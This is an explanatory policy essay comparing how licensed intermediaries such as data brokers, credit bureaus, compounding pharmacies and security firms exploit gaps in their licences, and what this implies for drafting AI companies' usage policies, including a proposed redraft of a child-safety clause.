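# How licensed intermediaries exploit gaps in their licences, and what this means for AI usage policies

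## What licensed intermediaries are and where their licences leave gaps

A licensed intermediary is a business that has permission to handle a sensitive product or power and stands between its source and the people it reaches. A pharmacy stands between drug makers and patients, and a credit bureau stands between lenders who report debts and landlords who check for them. Whoever grants the permission attaches conditions, and some intermediaries operate at the limits of what those conditions allow. Companies that develop AI models now grant similar permission to businesses that build products on those models.

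Uber, for example, needed a private hire operator's licence from Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to connect passengers with drivers there. In 2017 the authority refused to grant a new one, concluding that Uber was not a "fit and proper person" to hold it. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes the reasons. Uber companies had used a program called Greyball in other cities to identify officials posing as customers, show them a fake version of the app and stop them booking rides. The authority also cited failings related to public safety. In 2018 a court gave Uber a shorter licence than usual, after the company had accepted an independent board for its British business and a system for reporting alleged crimes.

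Transport for London was the licensor, the body that grants the permission and sets the terms. A licensor can be a state agency, a data supplier or an AI company. Uber was the licensee, the business that holds the permission and must keep to its terms. A permitted use is a purpose that the terms allow (US credit-reporting law calls it a "permissible purpose"). Many licensors ask for a certification, the licensee's own statement that its purpose is permitted. Many also set flow-down terms, conditions that the licensee must impose on its own customers.

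A breach is conduct that the terms of a licence plainly forbid. A gap is conduct that defeats the licence's purpose but falls outside its wording, falls within one of its exceptions, or happens where the licensor cannot see it. Greyball relied on the last of these, since officials who could not book rides could not gather evidence about them. A licensee that has used a gap can claim, often truthfully, that it broke no rule. A licensor deals with a breach by catching and punishing it, but a gap may call for new wording or a better view of what licensees do.

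### Four licensed trades

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, mostly about people who have never dealt with them. Many hold no state licence. A few American states, including California and Vermont, require brokers to register, but registration only lists a company and does not approve its customers or their purposes. The real limits come from statutes on particular kinds of record and from contracts with suppliers. Under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, a company that obtains motor-vehicle records may pass them on only for listed uses, such as insurance work. An app maker or credit bureau that sells data to a broker may also act as a licensor by forbidding certain uses or buyers. Brokers are tempted to sell more widely because reselling a file costs almost nothing, so revenue from each new class of buyer is nearly all profit. A broker also saves money if its product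 stays outside the legal definition of a credit report, because it then avoids the duties to check accuracy and investigate disputes.

Credit bureaus keep files on how people borrow and repay. No federal agency issues them an operating licence. Congress set out what they may do in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce. A bureau may release a report only for a permissible purpose, such as a loan application, insurance underwriting or a job application where the applicant has consented. The bureau is also a licensor, because customers must certify their purposes to it before they can order reports. It has a financial incentive to exceed these limits by selling the same file to marketers, or by not checking closely on a customer who pays well. Customers also have reasons to seek reports for other purposes.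 A litigant, for example, could use one to assess an opponent.

Pharmacies in the United States hold a licence from a state board of pharmacy, and those that dispense controlled drugs such as opioids also register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. A pharmacist may fill a prescription for a controlled drug only if a practitioner wrote it for a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist shares responsibility for judging whether the purpose is legitimate. Pharmacies may also compound a medicine, which means mixing it for a particular patient, without the approval that a manufacturer needs for a new drug. A pharmacy that oversteps these limits profits from volume, either by filling prescriptions it ought to question or by compounding so much that it is in effect a manufacturer.

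American states license private security guards and the firms that employ them, usually with a separate permit for firearms. In Britain, the Security Industry Authority licenses individual guards. The licence lets guards protect people and premises, but in most places it gives them little more power of arrest than any other citizen has. Clients will often pay for more than that, including holding suspects, watching people away from the premises, or doing armed work abroad. A firm can also cut its costs by giving shifts to subcontractors whose staff nobody has vetted.

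### The AI supply chain

A model provider develops an AI model and offers access to it. An API deployer builds a product, such as a customer-service assistant or a tutoring app, on a model it accesses through the provider's programming interface (API). A reseller, often a cloud company, sells access to a model that someone else developed. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, which changes how it behaves. Some fine-tuners do this on the provider's servers. Others download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without those servers, so the provider can't directly see what they do with it. End users use the finished product. One company can fill several of these roles at once.

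Providers set their conditions in a usage policy, the contract terms that govern what customers may do with the models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to individuals, API developers, customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of other companies' products. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. It can also loosen the terms for some customers. It runs programmes that adjust safeguards for approved applicants in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it has tailored contracts with some government customers.

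AI developers have no standard text for their usage policies. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy at that time had 69 of them, OpenAI's 46 and that of a smaller company, Writer, 14. A business that finds one provider's terms awkward may therefore find another's easier, or may not need to switch at all. In a blog post under the same title, Klyman points out that a company in a restricted industry can privately negotiate a permissive contract while regulators and the public still see the published policy. It is also unclear how far contracts with cloud companies and other distributors alter the published terms.

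AI companies have access controls as well as usage policies, but the controls do not always concern the customer's purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, treats account tiers and access permissions as the equivalent of licensing for each deployment. OpenAI has six usage tiers, and the documented thresholds for moving up are sums paid, from \$5 to \$1,000. Meeting them shows some ability to pay, which a pharmacy board would not accept as a test for a licence.

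The larger difference from a state licence is that a usage policy is a private contract, which usually no regulator enforces. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, and that account suspension was the only sanction anyone had used. They doubt that courts would help much. Model weights and outputs are probably not subject to copyright, so it is uncertain what the provider is licensing. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so the terms don't bind someone who takes a model's output from a public website without agreeing to them.

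Usage restrictions are weakest for open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that only 21.2% referred to a usage policy in their documentation. About 61% had permissive open-source licences, which grant rights so broad that they leave little legal room to restrict use.

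Governments do exercise some control. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce them, while Chinese rules require providers to act against illegal use. California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, comes closer to a statutory flow-down term. A provider must require its licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Governments can also intervene directly. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 the US government, citing cybersecurity, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. But none of these measures creates a licensing board that reads applications, inspects premises and hears complaints. The provider writes the terms, judges the violations and earns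 money from the customers it is judging. Of the four older trades, the data supplier that sells to brokers is the nearest match, because it too is a private company with revenue to lose.

Outsiders can see little of how providers enforce their usage policies. Klyman reports that three of the ten leading developers Stanford researchers assessed in 2023 disclosed their enforcement methods. A later edition of that assessment, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), has separate questions on enforcement methods and enforcement statistics, which is sensible because a company can describe a procedure it rarely uses.

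### Six ways round a licence

Most of the ways licensees in the older trades have got round their terms fit one of six patterns. Each pattern has a plausible counterpart in AI, though a usage policy that bans a practice shows only that the provider worries about it, not that it is common.

1. Relabelling the activity. The licensee changes the name or form of what it does so that a definition no longer fits. Pollman gives the case of Pandora, an internet radio company that bought a broadcast station so as to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations to individuals but exempts "wellness content", and a deployer could be tempted to file symptom advice under wellness.

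2. Stretching an exception. Jukebox operators in the 1920s, in another of Pollman's examples, escaped copyright fees through an exemption for coin-operated machines that lawmakers had meant for penny arcades. Usage policies have exemptions as well, for example for security testing that the owner of a system has authorised.

3. Certifying a false purpose. The applicant says what the licensor needs to hear. A customer of a credit bureau may claim to be screening a tenant, and a customer of an AI company may claim to be doing defensive research.

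4. Passing access down a chain. The licensee is respectable, but its customer's customer is not, and the terms get weaker or vanish on the way. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions.

5. Altering the product. The licensor approved one thing and the licensee supplies another, as when a pharmacy compounds its own version of a drug. Fine-tuning is the obvious AI parallel, and here there is evidence of harm: Henderson and Lemley describe how people have regularly modified openly available image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

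6. Returning after a ban. The business loses its permission and comes back under another name, or through an associate who still has it. Anthropic's policy has a clause against opening a new account, borrowing an existing one or giving access to someone it has banned.

Relabelling and stretching an exception usually exploit gaps in a licence, while a false certification is a breach wherever the terms require a true one. Resale and alteration can be either, depending on whether the licence forbids them. A dispute from February 2026 was plainly about breach. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training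 one model on the outputs of another. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic accused the three of getting past its regional and business restrictions. If Anthropic's account is right, the developers got access by disguising who was behind the accounts, not by exploiting an ambiguity in the contract.

### Three theories of why gaps persist

Economists and lawyers usually call such conduct regulatory arbitrage. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer set out the theory in an article titled "Regulatory Arbitrage" (abstract in TaxProf Blog, 2010). The parties to a deal exploit a difference between its economics and its treatment under the rules, restructuring it to lower the regulatory cost while leaving the economics much the same. Pollman quotes Fleischer's example of a company that would run most efficiently if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda for the tax. This choice is rational if the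 saving in regulatory cost exceeds the extra transaction cost of the new structure.

Fleischer lists five constraints on arbitrage: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. He thinks professional reputation and ethics have little effect in practice. Pollman adds public disapproval, which badly hurt Uber in London, but notes that it works only when the public can see what a company is doing. Applied to licences, the theory suggests that gaps will open first where the form of an activity is easy to change. A deployer can rewrite an app's description with almost no effort, whereas setting up a compounding laboratory takes equipment and staff. Public disapproval should also be a weak check on AI deployers while providers publish so little about enforcement. Both predictions are inferences from the theory and have not been tested on AI customers.

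Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that the term has become a catch-all for legal avoidance of every kind and period, and that using it so broadly encourages the view that all regulation is futile. The complaint is fair, because *S* > *T* explains why someone would look for a gap but is less help in predicting what the gap will look like.

The work of the legal sociologist Doreen McBarnet, much of it with Christopher Whelan, is more useful for that. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) defines creative compliance as keeping to the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. Its practitioners look for things the law does not mention, exemptions they can fit their affairs into, and rigid definitions they can avoid. British employers, for example, paid national insurance contributions on wages but not on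 shares, so financial firms began to pay part of their salaries in shares. When the government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange", firms switched to fine wine, which is easy to sell but has no such exchange.

McBarnet's best example concerns company accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was another company's subsidiary if that company owned more than half of its equity or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to keep a company's debts out of its group accounts could take exactly half the shares and let its bank take the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The company was not legally a subsidiary, but the parent still controlled every decision. In 1989 Parliament brought in a broader test, based on whether the parent actually exercised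 control. Companies then formed 50–50 joint ventures, in which each partner could say that it did not exercise control.

Scholars disagree about whether better-drafted rules would end arbitrage. Pollman cites the legal scholar Jordan Barry for the view that rules which accurately track the economic substance of a transaction would eliminate it, because they would leave no difference to exploit. McBarnet's evidence goes against this view. The 1989 definition was meant to capture substance, but companies still found loopholes in it. She also found that broad principles tend to turn back into rules, since businesses ask for guidance on how a principle applies and then treat the guidance as the new boundary. She concludes that the attitude of the regulated matters as much as the drafting. On her account, a licensor that adds a more exact prohibition should expect some licensees to move just outside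 it, and one that writes a broad principle should expect pressure to define it. Her evidence comes from large companies with expensive advisers, so her conclusions may apply less well to a two-person app developer.

Neither theory deals much with the middle of a supply chain. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) replaces the usual picture of a regulator facing a regulated party with three positions: the regulator (R), the intermediary (I) and the target (T) whose behaviour the rules are meant to change. Regulators use intermediaries, typically auditors, certifiers and credit-rating agencies, because they have something the regulator lacks, such as expertise or day-to-day contact with the target. The danger is capture, in which one party comes to dominate another that should act independently. Capture is more likely when the target pays the intermediary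 and can switch to another. Accredited private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before its fatal fire in 2012.

A licensed intermediary fits the model awkwardly because it has two roles. An API deployer is a target because the provider's usage policy restricts what it may do, and it becomes an intermediary as well when the provider relies on it to keep its own users within the rules. A pharmacy that has to judge prescriptions and a data broker that has to vet its buyers are in the same position. In each case the licensee is supposed to screen its own paying customers, and a customer it refuses can try the next pharmacy, broker or app. The model therefore predicts that flow-down terms will be weakest where licensees compete hardest for the same customers, unless the licensor can check on licensees without relying on their own reports.

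## Writing the definition of permitted use

A licence's conditions apply only to the people and activities its definitions cover, so a business may escape all of them by describing its product, staff or customers differently. American credit-reporting law is a detailed example, because data sellers have argued over its definitions for decades.

### When data becomes a "consumer report"

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) puts duties on a "consumer reporting agency" that supplies a "consumer report". The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines both terms, and together the definitions make a four-step test.

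1. Someone communicates information about an individual, in writing, by word of mouth or in any other way.
2. The information bears on at least one of seven things: the person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
3. Someone uses the information, expects it to be used, or collected it at least partly, to help decide whether the person is eligible for consumer credit, insurance, a job or something else on the Act's list of permissible purposes.
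4. The seller is a consumer reporting agency, meaning that it regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, in order to supply consumer reports to others.

The definitions are partly circular, because a consumer report has to come from an agency and an agency is a business that supplies consumer reports. A company that meets the definition of an agency takes on all the Act's duties, including checking who its customers are. Marketing is generally not a permissible purpose.

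Step 2 covers almost any fact about a person, so data brokers have concentrated on step 3. The CFPB's *Protecting Americans from Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024), a proposed rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out their argument. A broker says that it expects its buyers to use the data for marketing. Marketing is not on the list of permissible purposes, so the data is not a consumer report, and neither the Act nor its ban on selling consumer reports for marketing applies. On this reading, the sale is legal because it is for a forbidden purpose. The ban still has some effect only because the definition also covers data "collected" for a permissible purpose. A credit bureau that gathered income figures for lenders therefore cannot sell them to marketers, but a broker that gathered the same figures purely for marketing can.

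Courts have sometimes accepted the argument, for example where the broker had prohibited credit and employment uses and monitored its customers. But in 2005 a federal court in California held that ChoicePoint, a large data broker, should have expected its customers to use its data for purposes the Act covers, even though its contracts prohibited this.

A data broker that stays outside the Act by denying that it is a consumer reporting agency also gives up two legal benefits. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Regulate Data Brokers Using State Fair Credit Reporting Laws or DELETE Acts* that these agencies have a qualified immunity from claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Many state privacy laws also exempt businesses that the FCRA covers. A licensor could likewise offer advantages to those who come within a definition, though in credit reporting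 the advantages have plainly not been large enough to bring many brokers in.

### Spokeo's disclaimer

Spokeo, a company in Pasadena, merged information from social networks, data brokers and other sources into profiles of named people. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), it had sold these profiles to recruiters and background-screening firms since at least 2008. It bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms about employment checks, and offered special subscriptions to human resources departments. It used a "recruiters" tab at the top of its home page to urge them to "Explore Beyond the Resume". An employer that uses a profile to decide whom to interview satisfies step 3, so in the FTC's view Spokeo was a consumer reporting agency.

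In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that nobody could use its data for purposes the Act covers. But the FTC alleged that Spokeo did not cut off its existing customers or do anything else to make sure they had stopped using the data for those purposes. Those customers included businesses with high-volume access and subscribers who might have joined through the page for recruiters. The complaint also alleged that Spokeo had no procedures for finding out who its customers were or what they wanted the profiles for.

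Spokeo settled in 2012 for \$800,000. The FTC described the case as its first about the sale of internet and social media data for employment screening. Spokeo admitted no violation, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement*, from the consumer group PIRG, quotes the company's reply that it had never intended to act as a consumer reporting agency. If the allegations are right, that is a weak answer, because a company that sells profiles for use in hiring is supplying what the Act calls consumer reports, whatever it intended.

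Spokeo's advertising made the FTC's case unusually easy. A broker that sold the same profiles to the same recruiters without mentioning hiring would have left much less evidence of how it expected them to use the data. The CFPB lists other facts that regulators have considered as evidence of expected use, such as whether a seller screens its customers and audits what they do with the data. These facts all concern conduct, so a seller cannot change them by editing a web page.

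### Credit headers and anonymous data

Credit bureaus avoid the definition in a different way, by splitting a product into parts and arguing that one part is not a consumer report. The top of a credit report, called the credit header, typically gives a person's name, date of birth, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security number. Bureaus sell headers separately to buyers who have no permissible purpose. They argue that a name or a telephone number reveals nothing about creditworthiness or character, and that a header therefore fails step 2.

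The FTC gave them partial support. In a 2000 decision concerning the bureau Trans Union, it assessed each item in the header separately. It found that age was consumer-report information because lenders used it in granting credit, but that names, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers were not, on the evidence before it. An address might bear on creditworthiness, but the FTC had no evidence that lenders used it that way. FTC staff repeated in 2011 that identifying information was generally outside the definition unless someone used it to decide eligibility, and most courts have agreed.

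According to the CFPB, many bureaus and trade associations turned this case-by-case test into a blanket exemption by taking the position that identifiers are never consumer reports. Bureaus kept selling dates of birth in headers long after the ruling on age. The proposal cites a 2023 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found criminals selling access to header data that let buyers expose almost anyone in America for \$15.

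Bureaus also sell data that they have stripped of names or averaged over a group. One product that the FTC examined in the Trans Union case averaged credit data over areas of 5 to 15 households. Under the FTC staff's guidance, data without names can still be a consumer report if someone could reasonably link it to a person. The CFPB says sellers often assume that nobody could make that link, even when it is fairly easy. It cites research in which an algorithm could identify 99.98 percent of Americans from almost any dataset with as few as 15 attributes, such as gender, ZIP code and marital status.

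### The proposal to close the gap, and its withdrawal

The CFPB published its proposed rule in December 2024. Its main change would have made the seller's stated expectations matter much less. The original sale would have counted as the sale of a consumer report if anyone who received the data, even several sales later, used it to decide whether a person was eligible for credit or a job. The agency gave the example of a company that sells people's travel preferences for marketing. If the buyer used them to decide on a loan, the seller could have become a consumer reporting agency without expecting to.

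This would have been stricter than the FTC staff's guidance, which spares a seller that took reasonable steps and could not have anticipated the use. The agency deliberately made the proposal strict to give sellers a reason to watch where their data went. Its strictness is also the easiest part to criticise, because a careful seller's legal status would depend on what a stranger did.

Even if nobody used the information for a covered purpose, a seller would have been covered if it should have expected such a use, so it could not have protected itself by not asking questions. In almost any sale, credit history, credit scores, debt payments, and income or financial tier would have counted as information expected to be used for a covered purpose. A list of people with incomes below a certain level would have been a series of consumer reports, even if it gave nobody's exact income.

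The proposal would also have treated identifiers as consumer reports when a bureau had collected them to prepare such reports. One of the CFPB's better arguments was that Congress would not have needed a special provision allowing bureaus to give names and addresses to government agencies if identifiers were outside the Act. Businesses objected that they use headers to prevent fraud, check for money laundering and find missing children. The agency replied that many of these uses already had a permissible purpose, or could be permitted by a court order or the consumer's written consent. It asked for comment on an exemption for supplying identifiers to governments. Even under the proposal, a broker could have kept selling addresses that it had gathered from other sources and not for consumer reports.

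*Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (CFPB, 2025) withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, five months after it was published and with the agency under new leadership. According to the notice, the proposal did not match the agency's current interpretation of the Act, which it was revising, or its changed policy objectives, and commenters had questioned whether the agency had the authority to issue much of the rule. The credit bureaus' trade association welcomed the withdrawal and repeated its view that the proposal did not fit the plain text of the Act (CDIA, 2025). Because the new definitions never took effect, there is no evidence of how brokers would have responded to them.

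States may still act. In May 2026, the NCLC counted about half of them as having their own credit-reporting laws, though several cover only credit information. Vermont's definition of a consumer report is similar to the federal one but has no purpose requirement, so the argument about what a seller expected does not arise there.

### Contract guards and in-house guards

British security licensing has a gap for in-house guards. Under the Private Security Industry Act 2001, a guard who works for a contractor needs a licence from the Security Industry Authority (SIA), but one the venue employs directly usually does not, even if the work is identical. Door supervisors are the main exception and need a licence either way.

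The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing found, for example, that two people monitored the arena's cameras in the same role, but only one needed a licence, because he or she worked for a contractor and the other worked for the arena. The two therefore had different levels of vetting and training. The inquiry recommended reviewing the rule and requiring licences for businesses that supply guards. The Home Office's *Manchester Arena Inquiry* (2025), a consultation on both recommendations, describes further effects of the exemption. In-house employers can request only a basic criminal-record check, which leaves out "spent" convictions, which people no longer legally have to disclose for most purposes. Some make no check at all. A guard whose licence the SIA has revoked can also move to an in-house job.

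An employer can therefore avoid licensing by hiring its guards directly, without changing what they do. The saving is modest, since a licence costs £184 for three years and the required training for most categories costs between £220 and £350. The Home Office does not show that employers bring guards in-house to save this money, and many will have other reasons, but the gap matters to public safety whatever their motive.

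The consultation set out six options for in-house staff. The first two were to do nothing or to run a campaign to encourage better training. The Home Office expected little from a campaign, because the worst employers would have no reason to respond. The other four would license progressively more roles, starting with camera operators alone, then adding security guards, then bodyguards, and finally key holders and people who transport cash. For businesses, the options ranged from no change to a compulsory licence with checks on identity, criminality, finances and competence. The Home Office proposed no exemption for small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 99 percent of the industry and sometimes dissolve and reappear to hide fraud.

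The Home Office had no preferred option when it opened the consultation, which ran until 12 March 2026. It promised a summary of responses within 12 weeks of that date. In 2023, according to the SIA (2025), the department was not persuaded that compulsory licences for all businesses supplying licensed security would be proportionate.

In the same publication, the SIA says a guard cannot avoid the licence by calling himself a "glass collector" or a "security consultant", because what matters is the activity and not the job title. Under Parliament's definition, however, changing the guard's employer can remove the need for a licence. The SIA also reports that its spot checks usually find 98 percent compliance. That figure is of little use in assessing the in-house gap, since an in-house guard who needs no licence is complying with the law.

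### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and a broad one a standard. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, argued in 1992 that the two differ in when someone works out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this in advance for a rule, while a court does it afterwards for a standard, so drivers have to guess what the court will decide. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and enforce. A rule is better when the same kind of conduct comes up often, because the lawmaker does the work once and others don't have to repeat it in each case.

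Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards is mainly about cost, but the choice also affects how easily licensees can avoid the terms. With a rule, they can see exactly what they need to do to avoid it. This is true of the British exemption, where "under a contract" is a clear test that has little to do with safety, and it was true of the company-law definition of a subsidiary that McBarnet studied. A standard is harder to avoid but easier to interpret in one's own favour. The bureaus did this with headers, when they read a test that required them to look at each kind of information as permission not to look at all. The CFPB concluded that it needed bright lines, which it thought would be harder to evade and easier to enforce.

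Bright lines have drawbacks too, as the agency's three options for anonymous data show. The strictest would have required a permissible purpose for any data from a bureau's files, however thoroughly the bureau had anonymised it. This rule would be simple to enforce, but it would have cut off the National Mortgage Database, which federal agencies use to monitor the mortgage market. A second option would have covered data that anyone could link to a person. The mildest would have covered only data that someone could *reasonably* link to a person, such as data about a single household. The agency also considered extending this last option to data that a business used to make a decision about a particular consumer, or from which a recipient had actually identified someone. These two triggers are attractive because they depend on what people do with the data rather than on a prediction about technology.

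For expected use, the CFPB combined a rule covering four kinds of financial information with a standard, "should expect", for everything else. A broker that replaced income figures with a proxy might have escaped the list, but it would still have had to explain what it thought lenders wanted the proxy for. This combination is probably the best model for a licensor with determined licensees, although nobody has tried it on data brokers because the CFPB withdrew its proposal.

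An AI company's position differs from a legislature's in two ways. It judges a very large number of uses, which favours rules by Kaplow's reasoning. It can also rewrite its policy in days, whereas Parliament took years to revise its definition of a subsidiary. If licensees learn to get around a rule, the harm is smaller when the licensor can replace it quickly. However, the change burdens honest deployers, who may have built a product around the old wording.

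### How AI usage policies draw the line

Anthropic's usage policy follows the same principle as the SIA's answer about glass collectors. It regulates what customers do with the models and does not categorically exclude any industry. Screening and ranking job candidates counts as a high-risk use under the policy, even if the deployer calls itself a consultancy.

Other parts of the policy depend on purpose, which creates the same difficulty as in the FCRA. Anthropic forbids customers to combine personal data from several sources into profiles for sale without the subjects' awareness and agreement, but only where this furthers another prohibited use. A company like Spokeo today could say that it sells profiles for general interest and does not know how buyers use them. The clause does not specify whether a seller that ought to know is in breach. A separate clause against violating privacy rights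 might still apply, and Anthropic may well read its own terms strictly. No documented case shows a deployer making this argument, so the parallel is an inference from the policy's wording.

Age limits are a simpler example of the problem. Suppose a provider's terms require only that users be at least 18. An adult developer opens an account and builds a talking bear for five-year-olds. The children never open accounts with the provider, so the developer can argue that the age limit does not apply to them. Whether the argument works depends on who counts as a user and whether the provider has a separate rule for products.

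Anthropic's usage policy addresses much of this. It leaves age eligibility to the terms of service but counts the end users of other companies' products as users. It also requires products serving minors, defined as anyone under 18 regardless of jurisdiction, to follow additional guidelines and all applicable laws. The developer of the bear therefore cannot comply merely by being an adult.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* emphasises developers' responsibility for their users, telling them that they must ensure users comply with applicable laws, including those on child sexual abuse. It also warns that online exploitation affects products not aimed at children, which is useful for developers who think that having an adult audience is enough. However, an app can comply with the law and still be unsuitable for a ten-year-old. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety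 Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI published more specific policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can use in their own products. These cover matters such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay, and OpenAI described them as a starting point. They help developers who have already decided to protect teenagers, but they do not define which developers must do so.

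### A clause on children, redrafted

The weak point in Anthropic's clause is the word "serving". The clause gives one example, organisations that let minors "directly interact" with products built on its API, and otherwise leaves developers to decide whether they serve minors. A redraft on the CFPB's model, with a standard and a short list, might read:

> A customer must follow the child-safety guidelines for any product that uses our models if:
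>
> (a) the customer designs the product for people under 18 or markets it to them;
>
> (b) the customer knows, or would learn from reasonable checks, that people under 18 regularly use the product or receive its output before an adult has reviewed it; or
>
> (c) the product is a toy or a study aid for school pupils.
>
> This applies whoever holds the account and whatever the customer's own terms say about age.

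Suppose first that a developer copies Spokeo. The developer's app lets people chat with cartoon characters, and it adds "adults only" to its terms but keeps advertising on channels that teenagers watch. It could at least claim to serve adults under the existing clause. Under the redraft, its advertising brings it within (a), and the last sentence makes the disclaimer irrelevant. The provider can find the evidence fairly easily because advertisements are public.

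Another developer changes who the customer is, much as a British venue can change who employs the guard. It sells a bedtime-story app to parents, who open the account and press a button, and the child then listens alone. The developer says that it serves parents and that no child directly interacts with the model. Paragraph (b) covers this, because the child receives the output before an adult has reviewed it. Without the condition about adult review, the paragraph would be far too broad and would apply to a tool that helps teachers write worksheets. But the condition also creates a smaller gap. The developer could add a button marked "I have checked this story", which tired parents would press without reading anything. The provider would then have to say what counts as a review, and on McBarnet's evidence some developers would do only the minimum required.

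The hardest case is a developer that deliberately avoids learning how old its users are. Its companion app, which acts as a friend, asks nobody's age and deletes anything that might reveal it. "Would learn from reasonable checks" works like the CFPB's "should expect", so ignorance is no longer a complete defence. The provider still has to decide which checks are reasonable for a company with two employees, and developers will ask for a checklist. A fixed threshold, such as a tenth of users being under 18, would be clearer but would reward developers for measuring age badly. The provider could instead add companion apps to the list in (c), and would then not have to prove what the developer knew. However, services that admit only adults would have to follow rules written for children unless the provider made an exception for them.

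## Limiting exceptions

Most licences contain exceptions, because a rule that suits ordinary cases will be wrong for some unusual ones. An exception usually removes a requirement, such as testing a product or getting someone's consent, and the licensor accepts the extra risk because it expects few people to qualify. A licensee that can make ordinary customers qualify saves money on every sale and can undercut competitors who follow the main rule. Each sale may look reasonable, so a licensor that checks cases one at a time can easily miss how many there are. By the time it notices, the licensee has customers who would lose something if the licensor closed the exception.

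Weight-loss drugs that American pharmacies mix themselves are probably the best current example.

### What a pharmacy may mix for one patient

Section 503A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a state-licensed pharmacy compound a medicine for an identified patient who has a prescription. For example, a child may need a liquid version of a drug sold only as a tablet, or a patient may be allergic to a dye in the standard version. These medicines do not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they are exempt from some of the labelling rules and from the manufacturing standards that drug companies must meet.

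These exemptions would let a pharmacy copy any drug on the market, so Congress added a limit. A pharmacy may not compound "regularly or in inordinate amounts" a product that is "essentially a copy" of a commercially available drug. Foley's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products*, a law firm's note, sets out how the FDA applies this. A compounded drug is essentially a copy if it meets two conditions:

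- it has the same active ingredient as the commercial drug, in the same, a similar or an easily substitutable strength; and
- the patient could take the commercial drug by the same route, such as injection.

Even then, it is not a copy if the prescriber determines and documents that a change to the drug makes a significant difference for that particular patient. This exception to the limit therefore depends on a prescriber's statement. Orrick's *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs* (2026) gives examples of reasons that might be enough, such as an allergy to an inactive ingredient or a clinical need for a concentration that nobody sells. A patient's preference or a lower price is not enough.

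### The shortage and the added vitamins

Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite and blood sugar. People usually call them GLP-1 drugs, after one of those hormones. Demand outgrew supply, and in 2022 the FDA added both drugs to its drug shortage list.

A shortage listing suspends the ban on copies, so ordinary pharmacies could now compound the two drugs for any patient with a prescription. Outsourcing facilities, the larger compounders that section 503B allows to make drugs in bulk, could compound them too. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Permanently Close the Door on Compounded GLP-1s* (2026) puts the price of the compounded versions at roughly \$150 to \$300 a month, compared with more than \$1,000 for the branded drugs. Telehealth companies, which connect patients to prescribers online, advertised the compounded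 versions widely.

The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in October 2024, reconsidered when the compounders' trade association sued, and confirmed its decision in December. It declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. The association challenged both decisions in a federal court in Texas and lost both. The FDA gave compounders time to wind down, and the last grace period ended in May 2025.

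Many companies carried on. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, estimated that a million people were taking a compounded GLP-1 drug in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*. This is the best available figure, but Novo has an interest in making the problem look large, since it blames compounders for slowing its growth. Pharmacies working under section 503A do not have to report their output to the FDA, so there is no official count. If the estimate is right and each patient paid \$250 a month, the trade would be worth about \$3 billion a year.

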